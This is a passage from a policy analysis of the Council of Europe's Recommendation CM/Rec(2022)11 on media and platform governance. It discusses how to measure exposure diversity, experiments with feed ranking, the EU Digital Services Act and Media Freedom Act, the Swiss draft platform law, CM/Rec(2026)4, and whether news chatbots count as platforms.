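If five outlets supplied two items each, the result would be 1 ÷ (5 × 0.2²) = 5, making the second feed almost twice as diverse as the first when counted by outlet. If one company owns three of the five outlets, the shares counted by owner are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effective number falls to about 2.3. The first feed is then more diverse, provided A, B and C have separate owners.

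The result also depends on whether one counts what the platform shows or what people open. A user who sees five outlets but clicks on only one has an effective number of one when measured by clicks. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommendations that uses the same sum of squared shares, found that gaps in diversity depend on which of the two one measures. The drafters' term, "exposure", suggests counting what people see, but a regulator should ask for both figures.

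Counting sources also doesn't show whether their views differ, and five outlets may all carry the same agency report. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive measures, which capture variety in general, from normative ones, which reflect democratic aims. One set of normative measures includes "calibration" (how well a feed matches a user's interests), "fragmentation" (how far different users' feeds diverge) and the presence of alternative voices. These can conflict, since matching each feed closely to its user tends to make the feeds diverge. A government therefore has to decide what kind of diversity it wants before it can ask a platform to increase it. It should decide through the consultation under Principle 2, and should not let the platform choose whichever measure makes it look best.

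### What happens when the feed changes

The X experiment also tested something close to an opt-out. For seven weeks in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they turned it off. However, users who switched in one direction had chosen a different feed before the experiment from those who switched in the other, so unmeasured differences between them may also explain part of the result.

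The opt-out still has some use. The Recommendation aims for diverse exposure, and it would be troubling if governments judged feeds by whether they changed people's opinions. Among the 599 users who recorded their feeds at the end, those who turned the algorithm off saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. But an opt-out helps less once the algorithm has shaped which accounts a person follows, does little for someone who follows no news outlets, and helps only those who use it. Before the experiment, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the default matters more than the Recommendation's emphasis on choice would suggest.

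*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a feed with more quality journalism. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 American users saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 presidential election, and compared five alternative ranking systems with the platforms' own. One of the five, used by 1,444 people, added news from 95 credible and ideologically diverse sources, matched to each user's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

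The added news reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party's supporters relative to one's own) by a very small amount, 0.044 standard deviations. The researchers had designed the system to increase knowledge of the news but found no significant gain. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.068 standard deviations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. A change across a whole platform might have larger effects.

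The result is modestly encouraging for the Recommendation. Adding reputable news did no obvious political damage and may have done a little good. But the researchers assigned people to this feed, whereas the Recommendation envisages it as an option. If people enjoy a feed somewhat less, many will not choose it or will switch back. A government that relies on an alternative feed should check how many people still use it after six months, because its availability in a settings menu is little evidence that it works.

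### Quality and neutrality

CM/Rec(2022)11 calls for alternative feeds to guarantee the prominence of quality journalism "without discriminating on the basis of content or viewpoint". Taken literally, this is impossible, because ranking a news report above a cat video already discriminates on the basis of content. Neutrality between viewpoints is more realistic but still difficult. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on promoting quality journalism in the digital age* describe quality journalism in terms of truth, fairness, accuracy, independence and humanity, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about which newspapers are fair.

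The CDMSI addressed this problem in the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Prioritisation of Public Interest Content Online* (2021), which it adopted at the same plenary as the governance text. It warned that moving some content up hides other content, so that promotion can work as both propaganda and private censorship. A government may also want to promote reports that praise its policies. The CDMSI nevertheless favoured making public interest content more prominent, subject to safeguards:

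- An independent body, such as a media regulator or a self-regulatory organisation, should decide what counts as public interest content, using published and viewpoint-neutral criteria.
- The law should not let the government require platforms to promote its own statements, except in a public emergency.
- Platforms should keep these decisions separate from advertising, allow audits and report how promotion affects what people watch.
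- Outlets should be able to appeal against decisions to promote or demote content, with courts having the last word.
- Users and outlets should be able to opt out, and platforms should report how many people do.

These safeguards answer much of the objection, but they depend on the independence of whoever applies the criteria. In the invented country, a parliamentary majority appoints the whole media regulator, so the government could easily end up deciding which outlets the regulator lists as serving the public interest. The country should reform the regulator before it draws up the list, or give the task to someone else.

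Ranking criteria are easier to apply neutrally when they concern how an outlet works rather than what it publishes. Anyone can check whether a newspaper names its owners, corrects its errors and separates advertising from news. But such criteria have their own bias, since they favour established organisations over one-person newsletters, and outlets on one political side may be less willing to join a press council. An audit should therefore check which outlets gain and lose prominence. This requires classifying them by political leaning, as does any attempt to balance sources across the political spectrum. A regulator can use these labels to detect bias, but letting it set quotas for opinions would be risky.

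### Users' rights and media literacy

Under Principle 14, people should be able to take part in public debate without intimidation and, in principle, anonymously, though authorities may have justified reasons to identify someone who violates others' rights. Users should also have opportunities to take part in governing media and platforms. Neither the newspaper nor the platform should intentionally expose the private life of the man in the newspaper's video in order to harm him when no public interest is at stake.

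Principle 15 covers media and information literacy, meaning the ability to judge sources, recognise disinformation, understand ranking and use complaint procedures. States should fund programmes for all age groups, with particular attention to vulnerable groups and minorities, and should require media and platforms to report on their own efforts. Nobody should use these programmes to discredit particular outlets because of their viewpoints.

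The drafters added that literacy does not relieve states, media or platforms of their other responsibilities. A viewer who has learned to check sources still cannot watch a video that the platform has deleted, or know that a ranking system has kept another out of the feed. If the invented country's government answered complaints about the video platform with a school course on disinformation, it would meet part of Principle 15 but do nothing to meet Principles 12 to 14.

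## How to judge whether the Recommendation has been applied

The Committee of Ministers does not inspect countries for compliance with CM/Rec(2022)11. National reviews are voluntary and have no fixed date, so a government can go years without one, or publish a flattering one that nobody checks.

A country's laws may also match the principles without having been influenced by the Recommendation. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, for example, bars search engines and social networks with at least a million monthly users in the country from systematically disadvantaging journalistic content without good reason. This is close to what Principle 13 recommends, but the treaty took effect in November 2020, eight months before the experts published their draft.

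### Three tests

The reviewer should check whether a binding rule matches the principle by reading the text of the rule, including whom it binds and whom it exempts. A duty to explain rankings has little effect if the size threshold excludes every platform in the country.

One test is whether anyone with the power to enforce a rule has done so. Fines, court rulings and successful complaints are good evidence of enforcement. An absence of fines is harder to interpret, since platforms may be complying or the regulator may be idle. The number and length of investigations can help to tell which.

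One sign that the Recommendation has been applied is a citation in an official document, most likely the explanatory notes to a bill, a regulator's consultation paper or a judgment. Searching for the number works best, because translations of the title vary. A mention in a long preamble is weak evidence, but a passage that uses the Recommendation as a reason for a decision is much stronger.

The European Court of Human Rights has used an older recommendation, from 2000, in this stronger way. Irion and Ó Fathaigh (2026), in *Background Study to Inform the Development of a Guidance Note on Media*, describe a 2025 judgment against Azerbaijan over a refused broadcasting licence. The Court relied on the recommendation in holding that regulators must give reasons for their decisions. It also noted that the president appointed the regulator's members directly, which did not appear to follow the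 recommendation.

The rule and enforcement tests show whether people in a country have the protection, and the citation test shows whether the Recommendation itself made a difference. A newspaper that gets its video back is no worse off if legislators took the idea from elsewhere, so a reviewer should not mark a government down for failing the citation test alone.

### EU members: the rules

Two EU regulations cover much of Principles 12 and 13 and apply directly in all 27 EU member states. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. The European Media Freedom Act's rule on media content has applied since August 2025.

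| Duty under CM/Rec(2022)11 | EU rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users about moderation decisions | DSA, Article 17: reasons for removals, demotions and suspensions | Very little |
| Provide an appeal and independent review | DSA, Articles 20 and 21: internal complaints, then certified out-of-court bodies | The bodies' decisions do not bind platforms; small companies are exempt |
| Explain ranking | DSA, Article 27: main parameters, in the terms of service | No explanation for an individual item; small companies are exempt |
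| Assess the effects of ranking on human rights | DSA, Articles 34 and 35: yearly assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Only very large platforms and search engines |
| Let users opt out of personalisation | DSA, Article 38: at least one option without profiling | Only very large services |
| Give researchers data | DSA, Article 40: access to public data, and to other data for vetted researchers | Only very large services, and only for research on systemic risks in the EU |
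| Avoid interfering with media content | Media Freedom Act, Article 18: reasons and a chance to reply before a restriction | Only very large platforms, which still take the decision |
| Increase exposure diversity | No general duty | Nearly everything |

The Recommendation doesn't make clear when a platform must explain a demotion. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an explanation only when the platform demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its terms. The DSA gives out-of-court bodies 90 days to decide an ordinary appeal, which is far too long for most news.

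The Media Freedom Act is faster. Suppose the newspaper whose video showed a police beating were in an EU country, and the platform had more than 45 million EU users. Before demoting or deleting the video for breaking its terms, the platform would have to send the newspaper its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. To qualify, the newspaper would first have to declare, among other things, that it is editorially independent and subject to regulation or a recognised system of self-regulation. If the platform had reasonable doubts about that oversight, it would have to check with the regulator or self-regulatory body.

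This is weaker than the Recommendation, under which platforms should not override editorial standards with their own terms at all, but it does let the newspaper make its case while the story is still current. Van Drunen's objection that the Act leaves critical procedural steps to the platforms still holds, because the platform can delete the video even after hearing from the newspaper.

The largest gap is exposure diversity. A feed without profiling need not contain any news. A platform that assesses systemic risk must consider media pluralism, but this does not oblige it to offer a feed that gives prominence to quality journalism.

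Another gap concerns platforms that dominate a small country but have fewer than 45 million users across the EU. A service used by most Estonians could be exempt from all the duties in the table that apply only to very large services. Estonia could not simply impose those duties itself, because the DSA fully harmonises the rules in its field. National law may pursue other aims, such as media pluralism, but how far it can go is disputed. A reviewer therefore needs to know what an EU government was free to do before blaming it for a gap.

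### EU members: enforcement and citation

Much of the enforcement takes place outside the country under review. Irion and Ó Fathaigh explain that under the DSA, the state where a platform has its main establishment supervises it, but only the European Commission enforces the special duties of very large platforms. Most of the 25 platforms designated as very large, including YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X, have their EU establishment in Ireland. A review of Slovenia therefore has to cover decisions made in Dublin and Brussels as well as in Ljubljana.

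On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. It found that X's paid "verified" badge misled users, that X's ad archive was not transparent enough, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. For example, X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting such data independently.

The decision is good evidence that the EU enforces researcher access, which the Recommendation only encourages. It came almost two years after the Commission opened its investigation. None of the three findings concerned how X ranks posts, so the case does not show that the duties on ranking work in practice.

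The citation test gives a less favourable result. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, seven months before the MSI-REF draft appeared, so the Recommendation cannot be the source of its basic design. It could more plausibly have influenced the Media Freedom Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. Commission officials took an active part in MSI-REF's meetings and expressed interest in its texts, according to the Council of Europe's report on the last meeting, and some members remarked on the parallels with both EU laws. But the officials' attendance shows only that they could have borrowed ideas, and they could equally have brought EU ideas to Strasbourg.

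### Switzerland

Cole suggested in 2022 that the Recommendation could spread approaches like the DSA's beyond the EU. Switzerland is a good place to test this because it belongs to the Council of Europe but not the EU, and it had close contact with the drafting. Puppis, one of the rapporteurs, works at a Swiss university, and a media specialist from the Federal Office of Communications attended MSI-REF's last meeting.

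From 29 October 2025 to 16 February 2026, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, consulted on a draft law on communication platforms and search engines. Under the draft, large services would have to give reasons when they remove content or block an account. They would also have to handle complaints, take part in out-of-court settlement and be more open about advertising and recommendations. A service would count as large if at least a tenth of the population, about 900,000 people, used it each month.

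The draft matches a good part of Principle 12 and some of Principle 13, but it is not yet law. It becomes law only if the government submits a final version, both chambers of parliament pass it, and either the period for demanding a referendum expires or voters approve it. Switzerland therefore does not yet pass the rule test on these points, and there is nothing to enforce.

The best-documented influence on the draft is the EU. When the Federal Council ordered the work in April 2023, it said the new rules should follow the DSA where that made sense. Swiss officials may also have drawn on the MSI-REF meetings, but the draft's similarities to the Recommendation do not prove it, because the DSA contains the same duties. So far, the Swiss case suggests that EU rules can spread to a neighbouring country without much help from the Council of Europe.

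### Who cites the Recommendation

There is little independent discussion of the Recommendation. Cole, one of its rapporteurs, called it a "key recommendation" and an important step in modernising media governance. Another rapporteur co-wrote *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a study for a Council of Europe committee. The study discusses the Recommendation in one paragraph and presents it as part of a coherent body of standards, but does not examine whether any state has applied it.

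Irion and Ó Fathaigh, of the University of Amsterdam, were not members of MSI-REF, but they were also writing for the Council of Europe. They consider the Recommendation "of particular importance" for media regulators and quote it at length, especially on independence and on platforms' duty to report to regulators. They conclude that regulators need a dedicated framework, because the Recommendation acknowledges the changes in the media but doesn't fully update the standards for regulators' role.

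The European Court of Human Rights has given the Recommendation less attention. In January 2026, the Court's Registry prepared *Defending media pluralism and the democratic process in challenging times* as a background paper for a seminar of judges. Its selection of Council of Europe materials includes the 2022 recommendations on quality journalism and on election campaigns, but not CM/Rec(2022)11. The list is not exhaustive and does not bind the Court, but one would expect a paper on media pluralism to include the Recommendation.

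In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights took a position similar to the Recommendation's. It held that platforms have "duties of care and due diligence" when they manage content or play "a curatorial or editorial role", including through algorithms. These duties may grow with the reach of the content. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the Court's case law, reports that Judge Pavli's separate opinion welcomed this as a first step towards clarifying platforms' rights and duties.

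The preamble to the 2021 draft also refers to a "curatorial or editorial role", but the phrase was already in the Committee of Ministers' 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries. Its use in the judgment therefore does not by itself show that the draft had any influence. A reviewer who finds familiar wording in a judgment or a law should check older texts before attributing it to the Recommendation.

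It may be too early to judge whether the Recommendation has been applied. The recommendation that the Court applied to Azerbaijan was 24 years old at the time. Tech Policy Press' *The Council of Europe shows what good platform regulation looks like*, discussing a later text, argues that recommendations make up in "normative force" for what they lack in legal effect. The Azerbaijani case supports this for an established text on a narrow subject. CM/Rec(2022)11 covers almost everything in media policy, which makes it harder for a court to find a precise sentence to rely on.

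### What the Council of Europe has done since

The clearest citation of the 2022 Recommendation is by the Committee of Ministers itself, in CM/Rec(2026)4, adopted on 8 April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Online safety and empowerment of users and content creators* (2026) contains this text and its explanatory memorandum. The preamble lists the 2022 Recommendation, and the memorandum refers to it for the graduated approach. Paragraph 39 states that laws on online content, intermediaries' liability and platform accountability that might interfere with freedom of expression should align with the 2022 Recommendation's procedural principles.

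Paragraph 39 mentions only the procedural principles, the first five. On what platforms should do, the newer text sets out its own and more specific duties:

| Issue | CM/Rec(2022)11 | CM/Rec(2026)4 |
|---|---|---|
| Demoted content | Demotion can be moderation, but the duty to notify is unclear | Platforms should swiftly notify and explain restrictions on visibility |
| Independent appeals | No deadline | Swift, within "transparent time frames", but no fixed number of days |
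| Researchers | Platforms "encouraged" to share anonymised data | "Effective access", including to personal or confidential data after vetting |
| Lawful content | A "duty of care" is possible | States should use only risk mitigation, not content restrictions without a proper legal basis |
| Large platforms | No threshold | National law should set clear criteria for "platforms of significant influence" |
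| Follow-up | Evaluation at regular intervals | Governments should also report to the Committee of Ministers within four years |

The entry on lawful content addresses part of the criticism of "legal but harmful" rules. A government should not use a general duty on platforms to suppress speech that parliament has never restricted, but it may hold platforms to account for how they apply their own terms.

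The newer text also gives more guidance on small services. It exempts micro and small platforms from several duties, including external appeals and researcher access. But it leaves the definition of "small" to national law, so a state could still set the threshold to suit its own interests.

The four-year report, due by April 2030, is the biggest improvement for a reviewer. In it, governments are to describe the measures taken, the progress achieved and "any remaining shortcomings". The report is no more binding than the rest of the text, but its deadline makes it easier to notice if it is missing than a review with no due date. A government could also use the report to account for Principles 1 to 5, since paragraph 39 refers to them.

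CM/Rec(2026)4 does not fully replace the 2022 text, because it contains little on media ownership, subsidies or exposure diversity. A reviewer should use the 2026 text for platforms' duties towards users, and the 2022 text for media policy and for how governments make and enforce rules.

The CDMSI adopted the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* in 2023. They draw on CM/Rec(2022)4, the recommendation on quality journalism, and cover the use of AI from research to the distribution of news. They include a checklist for news organisations buying AI systems. The only guidance in Principle 9 is that media should disclose their use of algorithms and possible bias, so an editor choosing a supplier will find the guidelines more useful.

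The CDMSI's 2025 guidance note on generative AI and freedom of expression covers systems that produce text, images or sound. Brogi and Albanesi summarise its concerns as a loss of diversity in expression, personalised persuasion and new gatekeepers over information, and say it calls for human oversight, explainability and accountability. These remedies largely extend Principle 13 from the ranking of content to its production.

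In 2026, a new expert committee began work on media regulators in an environment dominated by platforms. It is to prepare a guidance note, for which Irion and Ó Fathaigh wrote their study. The existing standard on regulators' independence, the recommendation of 2000, covers only broadcasting. Nielsen, a committee member, writes in *Joining Council of Europe Expert Committee on media regulation and platforms* that regulators need a role and resources suited to today's media. He also wants the committee to consider how to limit the harm regulators can do, because would-be autocrats often try to take them over. This risk matters for Principle 12, under which platforms report to a regulator. In the invented country, whose regulator is not independent, stronger powers over platforms could make things worse.

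### Does a news chatbot count as a platform?

Suppose a resident of the invented country asks an AI chatbot what the town council decided about the local school. The chatbot finds three newspaper reports and writes a paragraph based on them. It has selected sources, put some information first and left some out, much as a news feed does. Whether the platform duties apply depends mainly on whether the chatbot connects participants in a multisided market.

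A chatbot that links to newspapers and sells advertising probably qualifies. Like a search engine, it brings together readers, publishers and advertisers, and its owner sets the terms on which publishers appear. A chatbot that charges a subscription and gives no links is much harder to classify, because the user deals only with the company, and any newspaper that licenses its articles is more like a supplier than a participant.

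The subscription chatbot doesn't fit the definition of media well either. It produces content and reaches an audience, and people may expect its news to be accurate. But the company that owns it may have no intention of acting as a news outlet, and no editor approves the answers. The company exercises some control by deciding which sources the chatbot should rely on. Because the drafters set no minimum number of criteria, a regulator could argue that the chatbot is media or that it isn't.

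CM/Rec(2026)4 defines platforms more narrowly, as services whose primary purpose, function or use is to connect users and help them exchange information "in publicly accessible forums". Search engines and news aggregators count only to the extent that they let users interact with each other. A private conversation with a chatbot does not meet this definition, and neither would the invented country's local aggregator if it only listed links. CM/Rec(2026)4 also states that platforms "do not produce content", whereas a chatbot does. It recognises that AI systems create new risks, but its platform duties do not apply to a chatbot that only answers questions.

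The older text is therefore more useful here. According to the Council of Europe's official summary, Principle 13 calls for those who develop and implement algorithmic systems to be accountable, without limiting this to platforms. A reviewer can reasonably apply its standards on transparency and bias to any chatbot that selects news for the public. The other duties need some adaptation. For example, the effective number of sources in an answer depends on whether one counts all the articles the system used or only those it cites, and users can see only the cited ones.

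EU law has a similar classification problem, since the strictest duties in the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, so it meets the size threshold for those duties. A country drafting a new law could avoid the problem by defining the service by what it does, such as selecting, ranking or summarising news for the public, whether or not it connects anyone.
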